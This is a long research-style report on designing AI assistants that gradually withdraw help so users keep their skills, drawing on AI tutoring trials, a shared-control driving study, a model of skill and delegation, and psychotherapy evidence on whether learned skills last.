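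Students then attempted the first question of the next unit before getting any new help. They got it right 66.2% of the time after a session with LearnLM, 60.7% after a session with a human tutor and 56.2% after a prewritten hint. LearnLM's advantage over the hints is convincing, but its advantage over human tutors is less certain, because the interval around the 5.5-point difference runs from 1.4 points in favour of the humans to 12.4 in favour of LearnLM.

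Human tutors also checked every message LearnLM drafted and approved about three quarters with little or no change. They stepped in most often to change the pace, because LearnLM kept asking questions after students had lost patience or had already understood. The result therefore reflects the combined work of LearnLM and an experienced tutor. An assistant that questioned students without a tutor's supervision might have led more of them to disengage.

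The British trial shared some features with scaffolding, although it did not compare faded with constant help. Help began when a student made a mistake, and the next unit began with a question the student had to attempt alone. A student who got that question right didn't get a tutor. Students in the Turkish trial could ask GPT Base for an answer before trying anything themselves. An assistant could follow the British pattern without keeping a detailed record of what each user can do.

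Other recent trials suggest that the way a lesson is organised matters. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested students some time after they had practised mathematics on a computer. Requiring students to get three answers in a row right did not by itself improve their later scores. Adding AI tutoring to that requirement produced marginally significant gains, mostly on material from the first exercise. The Hechinger Report describes another trial, in which all students had an AI tutor that avoided giving away answers. Students whose problems became harder or easier depending on how they were doing did better on the final exam than students who worked through a fixed sequence. That trial adjusted the difficulty of the problems, not the amount of help, so it supports fitting the work to the learner more than withdrawing help gradually.

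### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to gradually withdrawn or constant help from an AI assistant and followed them for months. Trials of AI assistants mostly test what kind of help to give, and studies of gradual withdrawal mostly used other kinds of help. A four-week study of AI-assisted fact-checking comes somewhat closer to following people for that long. The review *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that people judged claims more accurately while they had the assistance, but their accuracy on new claims straight after using it fell over the four weeks. It also describes an earlier experiment by Karny and colleagues that found neither a loss of skill nor any lasting benefit after AI help.

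A useful trial would need at least three groups: one with constant help, one with faded help and one with no AI. Ideally, a fourth group would get as much total help as the faded group, but spread evenly. Without it, researchers couldn't tell whether a benefit came from fading the help or just from giving less of it, which was also the problem in the lever experiment. They would have to test people without the assistant at the end of the trial and again a month or more later. They should also measure how well people work with the assistant, since most will still have one, and a small gain in unaided skill might not be worth six months of slower work.

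A trial of gradual withdrawal would also need to include people who aren't students. The existing trials mostly use short tasks with right answers, such as fractions, quizzes and puzzles. They can't show whether a programmer keeps her skills over two years of daily use, and they provide even less evidence about someone who uses an assistant to make decisions or to calm down at night. An assistant that gradually withdraws its help is feasible to build, since *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency (2026)* already describes an AI tutor that increases or reduces its help according to what learners do.

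Keeping people in their groups would be harder. In the first pilot for their coding trial, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about a quarter still did, and they eventually moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Those sessions lasted only about an hour. Over six months, many people in the faded group would probably turn to another assistant, and researchers would have to record how often they did.

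## How an assistant can raise and withdraw its help

An assistant usually has to adjust its help based only on what someone types, while a tutor sitting beside a child can see which block she picks up. Most AI tutors avoid this problem by fixing one level of help in advance, such as hints without answers. A few recent designs change the help as people work, or help people decide how much to ask for.

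### A ladder of help for each decision

Hou and colleagues, in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, distinguish how much of the work a tutor does from how much the learner must decide first. Their programming tutor, CoMeT, may write an entire program for a learner, but it must first ask about the decisions the program depends on.

The researchers listed these *decision points* in advance for each task. In one task, learners write a program that calculates bus fares. Children under 13 and people aged 60 or over pay $0.60. Everyone else pays $1.40, plus $0.30 if they travel before 9am or from 5pm onwards. Learners have to decide, for instance, whether the extra charge applies at exactly 9am.

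When a learner is stuck on a decision or asks CoMeT to write the code, the tutor climbs a ladder of support with three rungs:

1. It names the decision and points to where the answer can be found.
2. It asks again, with a specific hint.
3. It works through a smaller problem of the same kind and asks the learner to apply the reasoning.

If the learner uses none of this help, CoMeT makes that one decision itself, explains the choice and moves on to the next one.

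CoMeT keeps two records. The first is the set of decisions that are still open, U. If c is the set of decisions that the learner settles in turn t, then

Uₜ₊₁ = Uₜ ∖ cₜ

which means that CoMeT crosses the settled decisions off the list. The second record is the current rung, r. Let τ (tau) be 1 if the learner used the last round of help and 0 if not. Then

- rₜ₊₁ = 1 if τₜ = 1;
- rₜ₊₁ = rₜ + 1 if CoMeT gave help and τₜ = 0;
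- rₜ₊₁ = rₜ otherwise.

The last line covers questions that CoMeT can answer directly, which don't move the learner up the ladder. With two records, CoMeT can reduce its support for someone who is making progress on a decision but hasn't settled it.

Suppose the museum curator who wanted to learn Python tries the bus-fare task. The task leaves open whether nine o'clock is peak time and whether a 70-year-old who travels at eight in the morning pays the surcharge.

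| What the curator does | Still open | Rung | What CoMeT does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the finished program | Both | 1 | Asks about nine o'clock and points to the rule on peak times |
| Asks for the program again | Both | 2 | Repeats the question and draws attention to the word "before" |
| Says that nine o'clock is off-peak | Surcharge | 1 | Asks about the 70-year-old and points to the rule on seniors |
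| Says she doesn't know | Surcharge | 2 | Repeats the question and draws attention to the word "never" |
| Asks for the program | Surcharge | 3 | Works through a museum that charges extra at weekends, except for members |
| Asks for the program again | None, after the concession | Past 3 | Decides that the 70-year-old doesn't pay extra, explains why and writes the program |

The curator gets her program either way. The ladder restarts from the bottom each time she uses the help, so one difficult decision doesn't lead CoMeT to take over the rest. If she said she was giving up, CoMeT would concede the current decision at once.

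Setting τ is harder than applying the rule. To set τ, CoMeT first checks the learner's words and code against patterns the researchers wrote for each decision. If these checks are inconclusive, a language model gives a one-word judgment. If that is also unclear, CoMeT counts a sufficiently long message as success.

### What happened when people used CoMeT

Hou and colleagues compared CoMeT with two other tutors that ran on the same language model. The answering tutor replied to everything and wrote code on request. The questioning tutor only asked questions, unless a learner said they were giving up or had been stuck for a set number of rounds. In one sitting, 131 adults, nearly all aged 18 to 26, each did three Python tasks with a different tutor for each task. The order of the tutors varied.

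| Per session | CoMeT | Answering tutor | Questioning tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 2.98 | 3.34 |
| Frustration, from 1 to 5 | 2.44 | 2.02 | 2.73 |
| Learner asked the tutor to write the plan or code | 50% | 51% | 24% |
| Tutor put its own work into the learner's plan or code | 48% | 24% | 9% |
| Complete programs in the chat | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| Signs of distress | 8% | 1% | 16% |

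People reported more effort with CoMeT than with the answering tutor and less frustration than with the questioning tutor. The difference in frustration was modest. When the researchers asked at the end which tutor was most frustrating, 40 people chose CoMeT and 40 chose the questioning tutor.

Hou and colleagues also report that CoMeT gave the full answer in only 6% of sessions, against 16% for the questioning tutor and 60% for the answering tutor. For CoMeT and the questioning tutor, this figure includes only sessions that triggered the emergency concession for people who were giving up or stuck. As the table shows, CoMeT wrote complete programs in the chat about as often as the answering tutor did, but its learners had to face the decisions behind the code first.

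Nobody tested the learners without a tutor afterwards, so the trial can't show whether they learned more. It also left out 31 of the 162 people who started, and most of those 31 hadn't finished all three tasks. If some of them quit because a tutor frustrated them, the frustration scores are too low.

### Withdrawing help when nobody answers

A teacher can withdraw support when a pupil gives the right answer, but people often don't answer a chatbot's questions at all. The learner's next turn resolved the difficulty 37% of the time after CoMeT's first question about a decision, and 22% of the time after its third.

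CoMeT withdrew support 551 times during the trial. Of the 515 withdrawals the researchers examined, only 282 followed an answer to the question. In the other cases, the learner had most often pasted in a plan or program without replying. Some learners said everything was fine, asked for the code or wrote about something else.

CoMeT's choices to withdraw support were judged by the share of decisions open at that moment that it later had to concede. That share was 30% when the learner had given a full explanation, 26% when the learner had pasted a plan or program, 20% when the learner had only said that all was well, and 65% when the learner had written about a different decision.

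Hou and colleagues conclude that a tutor should check whether a learner's message addresses the decision the tutor asked about, and give less weight to how detailed the message is. They reason that the question already specifies what to decide and where to look. Whether the reply is on the right subject therefore shows whether the learner understood the question, however brief or thoughtful the reply is.

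The 65% is based on only 20 decisions. Across all messages that missed the point, excluding remarks about the interface, CoMeT later conceded 40% of the open decisions, compared with 29% for messages on the right subject. The interval for that difference is 2 to 22 percentage points. Someone who says "it's fine" and carries on may also give CoMeT fewer chances to concede anything, which would make short replies look safer than they are. Still, the result is evidence against CoMeT's practice of treating a long message as a success in doubtful cases.

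### Steering people toward what they can learn

CoMeT changes how much help someone gets with a problem they already have. A system that shares the controls of a car can also influence which problems the driver meets. *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang et al., 2026) uses this influence to help people practise in situations where they have something to learn.

In ordinary shared control, software blends the driver's actions with those of an expert controller. The expert's actions get a weight of α (alpha) and the driver's get 1 − α. When α is 0.8, the car mostly follows the expert, so a driver who takes a bend well may not know how much their own driving contributed.

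Proximal State Nudging adds an estimate of *learnability* for each state the car could be in, such as its position and speed before a turn. For a state s, this is

L(s) = expected score from s with help − expected score from s without help

Learnability is low on a straight road for a driver who can already handle one, because the driver scores about the same with or without help. It is also low in a skid that the driver couldn't recover from even with help. The software rescales learnability to between 0 and 1, then compares several short paths the car might take. In the racing study, it gave equal weight to a path's average learnability and to how well the path served the task.

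The algorithm then lowers the expert's weight where learnability is high:

α′ = α(1 − L)

If α is 0.8 and L is 0.75, the expert's weight falls to 0.2. The driver therefore gets the most control where the estimated benefit of practice is greatest. This method withdraws help by situation, so a driver could get little help on one bend and a lot on the next.

A weakness of the estimate is that it measures how much help improves the result, not how much the person would learn without help. An autopilot does enormously better than a complete beginner who would crash the plane, but the beginner might learn very little from trying to land alone.

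The researchers tested the method with 60 people, mostly university students, in a driving simulator. Half drove a racing circuit and half practised parallel parking. In each task, ten people practised with Proximal State Nudging, ten with ordinary blended control and ten without help. Everyone drove unaided before and after the practice.

On the circuit, people who had practised with Proximal State Nudging improved their unaided lap times about five times as much as those who had used blended control. They also had roughly half as many collisions during practice as people who practised alone. But people who practised alone improved their lap times the most. Proximal State Nudging brought people closer to an expert's line than solo practice did, and made their steering and braking smoother. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that people practising alone may have concentrated on speed and neglected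 other parts of good driving.

In the parking task, the clearest benefit appeared when people started from an angle they hadn't practised, where the gains were more than seven times those from blended control. This suggests they had learned something general about parking. Several described learning where to turn the wheel, while people who practised alone more often mentioned getting used to its sensitivity. With only ten people in each group, though, that ratio is imprecise. The study also didn't test whether the skill lasted beyond the session.

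The human studies also didn't test whether the method could follow a learner's progress. The researchers estimated learnability in advance from other novices' driving and kept the estimate fixed for the hour. In earlier tests with simulated learners landing a spacecraft, they updated it every 30 attempts.

They suggest extending the method to coding, where an assistant could supply a single word, a line or a whole function. This would require a way to score half-finished code with and without help. Nobody has a score like that for a decision about a job offer.

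### Showing people what their requests mean

Another approach leaves the help as it is and tries to change what people ask for. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tested this with 704 adults in the United Kingdom who practised fractions. Most had an assistant that gave them guidance by default and the complete answer if they explicitly asked. After ten practice problems, everyone did six new ones without AI.

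Some people also got *metacognitive feedback*, which is information to help them notice and manage their own thinking. After each problem, a short text described how they had used the assistant, explained what this meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding. A chart placed the work on a scale from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The feedback never included advice to ask for less help, and the assistant never refused to give an answer.

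The researchers also tried rewarding people for relying less on the AI, both on its own and together with the feedback. A correct answer normally earned ten points however people got it. Under the reward scheme, it earned ten only if they had used no AI or asked just for guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the complete answer.

| | Asked for the complete answer | Correct on the test without AI |
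|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant with reward | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant with both | 10% | 64% |

Maier and colleagues report the effects as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 1 means no difference. Feedback roughly halved the odds that a given person would ask for the complete answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised their odds of solving a later test problem by about half (odds ratio 1.51).

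These ratios sound larger than the differences in the table, which are around five percentage points. Most people never asked for a complete answer, so feedback had little to change for them. The ratios are also uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.22 to 1.00 for handing over answers and 0.98 to 2.33 for the test. Both results were statistically significant in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the direction the researchers predicted, but they would have narrowly missed the usual threshold in a two-sided test.

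Feedback seems to have worked mainly by interrupting a habit. About the same proportion of people asked for at least one complete answer with or without feedback. But after asking for one, people without feedback asked for the next answer too in 70% of cases, compared with 56% for people with feedback.

The reward had no detectable effect on requests for complete answers or on test scores. It did make people less likely to use the assistant at all, which suggests that they avoided it instead of asking for better kinds of help. The reward was points with no cash value, so a larger incentive might work differently.

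People who had the assistant without feedback or rewards did about as well on the test as people who had no assistant. Maier and colleagues think this may be because their assistant gave complete answers only on request. Fewer than 40% of that group ever asked for one, whereas 61% of those in a study by Liu and colleagues said they had used the assistant mainly for answers. Making people ask for the full solution may therefore prevent some harm. Feedback only brought people back to about the level of those who had practised alone.

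Of the designs tested so far, this one comes closest to letting users decide. With it, the translator could keep asking for finished invoices after reading that she was getting no practice at writing them. But people who got feedback weren't detectably better at predicting their own test scores, so the feedback may have changed their behaviour without giving them a more accurate idea of their ability.

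### When skill and delegation change each other

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study what happens when someone chooses, every day for years, between working alone and asking an assistant. Ten fraction problems can't show these long-term effects. The model describes a person by two numbers between 0 and 1. Skill, θ (theta), determines how well the person works alone, and delegation, p, is the share of tasks they give to the AI. The AI has a fixed skill, θₐ.

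In the main version of the model, the two numbers change according to

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

The first equation describes learning and forgetting. The term (1 − p)(1 − θ) is the gain from practice, which is larger when the person does more tasks alone and has more left to learn. The term Δpθ is the loss from not practising, where Δ sets how quickly unused skill fades. The factor θ(1 − θ) slows all change when skill is near 0 or 1 and keeps it between them.

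The second equation describes how people respond to results. The shortfall of a person's work is (1 − θ)², and the shortfall of the AI's work is (1 − θₐ)². The person delegates more when the AI's shortfall is smaller than their own, and less when it is larger. The constant κ (kappa) sets how quickly they adjust.

If people always delegated the same share p of their tasks, everyone with some initial skill would end up at the same level, (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp). With Δ = 2, someone who delegated half their tasks would settle at a skill of one third.

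Once a person adjusts how much they delegate based on results, there are two stable outcomes. They are either fully skilled and delegate nothing, or have no skill left and delegate everything. The second outcome arises because less practice reduces their skill, which makes the AI's work look better by comparison, so they delegate more and practice even less.

Suppose two people start with a skill of 0.4, under the values Huang and Vishnoi use in their illustrations (θₐ = 0.5, Δ = 2 and κ = 3). One initially delegates 15% of her tasks and the other 30% of his. Both are slightly worse than the AI, so they begin to delegate more, but they still practise enough to improve. The first overtakes the AI while she is delegating less than a fifth of her work, and from then on she delegates less and keeps improving. The second reaches a skill of only about 0.43 before delegation leaves him too little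 practice to keep improving, and his skill then declines toward zero.

If the AI's skill is 0.8 instead, the first person has to improve much more before her own work looks better than the AI's, and she keeps delegating more in the meantime. Her skill peaks at about 0.47 and then falls toward zero too. Huang and Vishnoi prove that, in general, as the AI gets better, people need to start with more skill or less delegation to avoid this decline.

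They also prove that anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI will eventually do worse with it than if they had practised alone, even if it helps at first. This depends on the assumption that practice alone leads everyone to perfect performance in the end. Someone whose skill would level off below the AI's might never be better off without it.

A more capable AI also makes the low-skill outcome less harmful while the person can use the AI. If they delegate everything, their work has the same shortfall as the AI's, which is 0.25 when θₐ is 0.5 and 0.01 when θₐ is 0.9. At 0.9, their work is nearly perfect while the service is running, but they can do nothing when it goes down.

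Huang and Vishnoi examine several ways to make the skilled outcome more likely. One is to attach a perceived penalty to delegation, for example by making people more aware of the practice they are giving up, as Maier and colleagues tried to do. In the model, a penalty of 0.21 would make an AI with a skill of 0.8 only as tempting as one with a skill of 0.5, which would be enough for the person who started by delegating 15% to reach the skilled outcome. They also consider having people cut back on delegation faster when they see the AI do worse than they would, and having teachers mark down AI-generated work when they detect it.

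The model suggests that beginners are at the greatest risk, so they should practise alone early on. This conflicts with evidence that beginners learn more from studying worked solutions than from struggling with problems, because the model's main version assumes that people learn nothing from work they delegate. When Huang and Vishnoi let people learn from the AI's output, the low-skill outcome is still possible, but people who reach it keep some skill.

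The model is stylized and hasn't been fitted to real people. It also leaves out every reason for delegating except performance. The graduate student who decided that writing code was a poor use of her time, for example, wasn't just comparing her code with the AI's. The model is most useful for explaining how two similar people could end up far apart.

### What it costs to withhold help

Holding back help can protect a user's practice only if they keep using the assistant. Students who want a solution can often get one elsewhere, and some stop cooperating. Hou and colleagues cite a classroom study in which pupils given a chatbot that only asked questions did the minimum at first, then refused to cooperate.

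Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*, measured how often students bypass limits on an AI tutor's help when they are free to. In one weekly lab of a large programming course, 885 students used a tutor that explained ideas but didn't write code unless they pressed a "See Solution" button. Half of the students pressed it for at least one of the three problems, and 14% for all three.

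Many of the students who used the button were stuck, and some of these had already tried several times. Others were short of time, wanted to check their own answer or were curious about what the tutor would write. One admitted to being lazy, and another wrote "don't give us the option to be lazy". That student seems to have wanted a limit that students couldn't lift, so offering a choice doesn't suit everyone. Among those who didn't use the button, some thought they would learn more without it, and some felt that using it would be cheating even though their teachers had allowed it.

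Students who used the button for all three problems averaged 66 on supervised exams, compared with 73 for those who never used it. A single lab can't explain much of that gap. Weaker students probably needed the solutions more often, so a strict limit would restrict them most.

The figure of one half may exaggerate how much students dislike limits in general. The limited tutor didn't receive the text of the problem, so students had to describe it themselves, which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge may have been frustrating. But giving a tutor more information doesn't necessarily make it more popular. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (2026), Eastwood, Denny and Narne randomly assigned 132 programming students to one of four AI tutors. The lowest-rated tutor taught by asking questions and had full information about the problem and the students' code. Its students also felt less supported in finishing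 the tasks.

Tests of AI tutors often assume that students will cooperate, so they miss students' attempts to bypass the tutor's guidance. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,490 tutoring conversations from nine collections. Four were assembled to show or test good tutoring, some with simulated students, and five came from chatbots that real students used. Students in those five were less likely than those in the other four to answer the tutor's questions or try its suggested next step. They often ignored these and asked for what they wanted, which is easier with a chatbot than with a human tutor because nobody will think them rude.

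Neagu and colleagues argue that ignoring the tutor isn't always bad for learning. A student who understands the method and wants to check one formula may know better what she needs than a tutor that keeps asking her to explain her reasoning. If so, the tutor is wrong about her goal, and more questions would waste her time.

In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026), an instructor describes giving a class of about fifteen students a chatbot that asked questions instead of giving answers. It worked very well for students who were willing to engage, but was useless for those who wanted the answer, because an unrestricted model was "two browser tabs away". The instructor then changed the assessment. Students can use AI to write the code, but they now have to show that they understand it by explaining their work in a one-to-one conversation. A company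 that offers a general-purpose assistant can't require its users to take such an assessment.

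## Do skills learned in therapy last and carry over to daily life?

A programming student can show in a short conversation whether she understands her own code. Someone who has learned to handle panic attacks with an assistant's help may not find out how well he learned until months later, when he has an attack on a crowded bus and his phone is dead. Reducing the assistant's support because he seems to be coping is defensible only if the skill lasts and carries over to situations like that one.

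### Getting a skill to spread

Stokes and Baer (1977), in *An Implicit Technology of Generalization*, reviewed research by behaviour therapists and found that the most common approach to generalization was "Train and Hope". A therapist might teach a withdrawn boy to start conversations in the clinic and then check whether he also started them in the playground, without having done anything to make that more likely. Stokes and Baer thought therapists should plan for a skill to spread as deliberately as they plan to teach it. *Generalization and Maintenance of Prosocial Skills* (2026), a review of how researchers now use Stokes and Baer's ideas, lists the eight other methods the pair described.

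Suppose a man who finds it hard to refuse his brother's unreasonable requests rehearses with an assistant that plays the brother. If the assistant does nothing else, it is using the "train and hope" method, which teaches a skill without planning for its use in daily life. The other methods suggest what the assistant could add.

| Method | What the assistant could do |
|---|---|
| Sequential modification: check where the skill has spread and train it where it hasn't | Ask how he gets on at work, and rehearse with a pushy colleague if he still gives in there |
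| Natural maintaining contingencies: choose behaviour that everyday life will reward | Start with a small refusal that wins him a free Saturday |
| Sufficient exemplars: teach enough different examples | Play a salesman and a neighbour as well, then see how he does with someone he hasn't practised on |
| Training loosely: vary the incidental details | Switch between voice and text, and make the brother charming one day and sulky the next |
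| Indiscriminable contingencies: make rewards hard to predict | Praise only some of his attempts |
| Common stimuli: bring parts of the real setting into practice | Use the brother's own phrases, and suggest practising in the kitchen where he takes the calls |
| Mediated generalization: teach something he can carry with him | Help him settle on one sentence, such as "I'll ring you tomorrow", that works with anyone |
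| Training to generalize: encourage new uses directly | Ask where else he could say no, and follow up when he tries |

Stokes and a later coauthor, Osnes, condensed these methods into three principles. They advised therapists to use rewards that already exist in a person's life, train with varied examples, and include something that links the training to the places where the person will need the skill. *Beyond intervention into daily life* summarizes these principles in a review of programmes for young children with autism.

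The first principle is a particular problem for assistants because many of them praise almost everything a user tries, and the brother won't. If praise keeps the man practising, he may refuse confidently in the app but give in on the phone. A free Saturday is a better reward because it doesn't depend on the assistant.

Much of the research behind these methods concerns children, so for adults who practise with a chatbot, the table lists methods that are reasonable to try. The man can take an assistant on his phone to his brother's house, which makes it easier to practise where the skill matters than it would be with a therapist in a clinic. But if he has the assistant with him everywhere, he may learn to refuse people only when he can consult it first.

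### What remains when therapy stops

The best evidence on whether therapy's benefits last comes from studies of depression. Antidepressants protect people who are taking them but don't teach skills, so researchers can compare people who stop medication with people who stop therapy. If therapy's benefits last, people who stop therapy should become depressed again less often than people who stop medication.

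*Prevention of Relapse Following Cognitive Therapy vs Medications* (Hollon, DeRubeis and colleagues, 2005) compared relapse after the two treatments in people with moderate to severe depression. The researchers randomly assigned 60 people to 16 weeks of cognitive therapy, a form of CBT that focuses on testing and changing unhelpful beliefs, and 120 to medication. About 58% of each group improved enough to enter the next stage. The researchers then ended therapy for those who had responded to it. Of those who had responded to medication, half kept taking it and half unknowingly switched to identical dummy pills. The researchers defined relapse as a return of depression for at least two weeks.

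| Treatment that had worked | What happened over the next 12 months | Relapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive therapy | Therapy stopped, apart from up to three booster sessions | 31% |
| Medication | Medication continued | 47% |
| Medication | Dummy pills replaced medication | 76% |

People who had finished therapy did much better than people who stopped medication (31% against 76%), a gap that is hard to put down to chance even with about 35 people in each group. They probably did no worse than people who kept taking medication (47%), though that smaller gap could well be chance.

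In the second year, Hollon and colleagues ended all treatment, including booster sessions, for everyone who had stayed well. Depression returned in 5 of the 20 people who'd had therapy and 7 of the 14 who had just stopped medication. These numbers are small, but the difference suggests the benefit didn't depend on continued contact.

These percentages describe only people whose treatment had worked. Of the 60 people who started cognitive therapy, about 37% responded and stayed well for a year, and 25% for two years. A designer who applied the 31% relapse rate to everyone who starts a course would be far too optimistic. Comparing only responders also weakens the randomization, because therapy and medication may work for different kinds of people, and one group may have been less likely to relapse anyway.

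Other trials point in the same direction. *Does cognitive behaviour therapy have an enduring effect* (Cuijpers, Hollon and colleagues, 2013) combined nine of them, with 506 patients followed for 6 to 18 months. The odds of avoiding a relapse were 2.6 times as high after CBT as after medication that had been stopped (95% interval 1.6 to 4.3). For every five people who had CBT instead, about one more stayed well. In the five trials that compared CBT with continued medication, the odds were 1.6 times as high after CBT, but the interval ran from 0.97 to 2.72, so there may have been no difference.

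*Enduring effects of psychotherapy, antidepressants and their combination for depression* (Voderholzer, Barton et al., 2024), a stricter review, included only trials with at least 12 months of follow-up after treatment ended. People who'd had psychotherapy were 42% less likely to relapse than those who'd had medication alone. But only two of nine trials individually found a clear advantage for psychotherapy. The trials also defined relapse differently, and people could get other treatment during the follow-up.

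The benefit of therapy can last for years. *The effect of CBT and its modifications for relapse prevention* describes a trial by Bockting and colleagues in which CBT reduced the rate of relapse into depression by 29% over five and a half years. People who'd had four or more previous episodes benefited most. Their rate fell by 54%, although many of them still relapsed. The effect for people with fewer episodes was small and uncertain.

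### Two disputes about these results

Hollon (2020), who led the 2005 trial, asks in *Is Cognitive Therapy Enduring or Antidepressant Medications Iatrogenic* whether antidepressants might relieve symptoms while prolonging the underlying episode of depression. (A treatment is iatrogenic if it causes harm.) Most episodes eventually end without treatment. If antidepressants do prolong them, people who stop the medication would still be in an episode that would otherwise have ended. Therapy would then look protective by comparison even if it had taught patients nothing lasting.

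The comparison with continued medication doesn't settle this, because the medication may still be holding symptoms down. To learn how much of the difference comes from skills, researchers would need to compare people who recovered through therapy with people who recovered without either treatment. Until they do, the figure of 76% shows only that stopping medication early is risky. Hollon and colleagues stopped it after only four months to test whether therapy had a lasting effect, and they stressed that nobody would recommend this in ordinary care.

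For anxiety, researchers dispute whether the benefits of therapy last longer than those of other treatments. *Enduring effects of psychological treatments for anxiety disorders* (Bandelow, Sagebiel and colleagues, 2018) combined 93 trials and measured improvement since the start of treatment, in standard deviations. People who had CBT had improved by 1.37 when it ended and by 1.56 two years later. People who took medication also kept most of their improvement, with 1.38 at the end and 1.23 after two years, and the difference between the two treatments could have been due to chance. People given a placebo stayed at roughly the same level, with 0.89 at the end and 0.97 at follow-up.

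Bandelow and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that many people would have improved anyway. People tend to enter trials when they feel particularly bad, and some feel better later whatever treatment they get. Others may have restarted medication or found a new therapist during the follow-up. When a trial stopped measuring people early, the researchers also carried the last score forward, which may have hidden some relapses.

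Given these results, a stable score six months after an assistant withdraws its help would be weak evidence that the assistant had taught someone a skill. The designer would need a comparison group of people who had equally bad weeks at the start but weren't taught the skill. The results don't show that the effects of CBT for anxiety fail to last.

### Whether people stay well because of what they learned

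Hollon and colleagues say it "remains unclear" how cognitive therapy produces its lasting effect. Their patients tested their beliefs in homework from the first session on, and spent much of the later sessions anticipating problems that might arise after therapy. The researchers had the impression that patients at first had to apply the skills deliberately, and that the skills became second nature as the patients' beliefs changed.

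Strunk, DeRubeis and colleagues (2007), in *Patients' Competence in and Performance of Cognitive Therapy Skills*, studied the 35 people in the trial who had responded to therapy. Those who showed better command of the skills were less likely to relapse in the following year, even after the researchers accounted for how depressed they still were. This is consistent with the skills protecting them. But the researchers didn't randomly assign how well people learned the skills, and people who find the exercises easy may have other advantages that protect them from depression.

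Behavioural activation helps depressed people return to activities they have been avoiding, but does little to address their beliefs directly. *Randomized Trial of Behavioral Activation, Cognitive Therapy, and Antidepressant Medication* (Dobson, Hollon and colleagues, 2008) found that people who'd had behavioural activation did almost as well after treatment as people who'd had cognitive therapy. If the effects of both treatments last, learning to question one's thoughts can't be the only thing that protects people. A person who has started seeing friends again may stay well partly because the friends keep calling, which is the kind of reward from everyday life that Stokes and Baer meant.

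This distinction between relief and learning matters for the shopkeeper who asks his assistant to calm him down every night. If the assistant only comforts him, the effect may be like that of medication. It can be worth having, but he shouldn't expect it to last after he stops. If the assistant helps him test whether his suppliers are about to abandon him, or gets him to ring one of them in the morning, he has a chance of learning something that lasts.

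### Booster sessions

People who finished cognitive therapy in the 2005 trial could still have up to three booster sessions in the first year, at least a month apart. Some scheduled them in advance, for example after one, three and six months, while others saved them in case they needed them. They used some sessions to stop a crisis from becoming a relapse, and others to practise preventing relapse or to review recent events. The trial didn't compare people with and without boosters, so it can't show how much the sessions helped.

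Better evidence comes from a randomized trial reported in *Preventing Recurrent Depression Using Cognitive Therapy With and Without a Continuation Phase* (Jarrett, Kraft and colleagues, 2001). People who had responded to cognitive therapy either stopped or had ten more sessions over eight months. During those months, an estimated 10% of those who continued relapsed, compared with 31% of those who stopped. Over two years, the benefit was clearest for people whose depression had started early in life or who hadn't been consistently well toward the end of the original therapy.

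Ten sessions are more than most people mean by a booster and amount to a second, slower phase of treatment. The result still supports basing the amount of further help on how stable someone's recovery is. A person who has been well for two months could manage with an occasional check, while someone whose good weeks alternate with bad ones should probably keep more support.

An assistant could offer booster sessions at almost no cost, but users could also start one at any time. Someone with only three sessions to last a year has a reason to try his own methods before using one. If he can talk to the assistant whenever he feels worse, he may return to nightly conversations without noticing. The assistant could be designed to encourage him, before each conversation, to write down what he has already tried, but it should help him even if he doesn't. In an emergency, he should get help immediately.

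### When the helper becomes a safety signal

A helper's presence can also interfere with learning. In exposure therapy, people face what they fear until they learn they can cope with it. Suppose a woman avoids buses because she fears a panic attack would make her collapse. Her therapist asks her to ride buses repeatedly, and she finds her heart races but she doesn't collapse.

If her sister comes on every ride, she may conclude instead that buses are safe when her sister is there. Psychologists call the sister a *safety signal*, something a person associates with the absence of danger. On one influential account, exposure teaches the woman a second expectation that competes with the old fear rather than erasing it. This expectation is partly tied to the circumstances in which she learned it, so the fear can return when they change, for example when her sister is on holiday.

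In *Effects of a Safe Person on Induced Distress*, Carter, Hollon and colleagues (1995) had people with panic disorder breathe air with extra carbon dioxide, which can bring on the sensations of panic. Those who had someone they considered safe with them were less distressed than those who were alone. This shows that companions bring relief, but not that the relief prevents learning.

The evidence is mixed. *Safety Behaviour Does Not Necessarily Interfere With Exposure Therapy* (Milosevic and Radomsky, 2008) compared people afraid of snakes who could use protective equipment during exposure with others who couldn't, and found that both groups improved by similar amounts. People may also begin a treatment with protection that they would otherwise refuse. Some therapists therefore allow protection early on and remove it later, which is a form of fading.

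An assistant is a safety signal that is unusually easy to carry. The woman could have it talk to her through her headphones for the whole journey, then credit it with getting her home. She might give it the credit even if she never opened the app, because she knew she could. A designer who wanted her to learn to travel alone could have the assistant help her plan the ride and discuss it afterwards, but stay silent during the ride itself. Later she could leave the phone switched off in her bag, and eventually take a short ride without it.

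This seems to conflict with the research on couples, in which people who were confident of a partner's help acted more independently, but the two findings are compatible if what matters is how people explain their success. Someone who thinks "I managed it, and I could have called my sister" has learned more about herself than someone who thinks "I managed it because I could have called my sister." An assistant could ask the second person what she thinks would have happened without it, and suggest testing that prediction when she is ready.

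Therapists have less reason to remove a safety signal that protects against a real danger. A man with severe epilepsy who carries an alarm, for example, would learn nothing useful about his fears by leaving it at home.

### Reassurance that keeps doubt going

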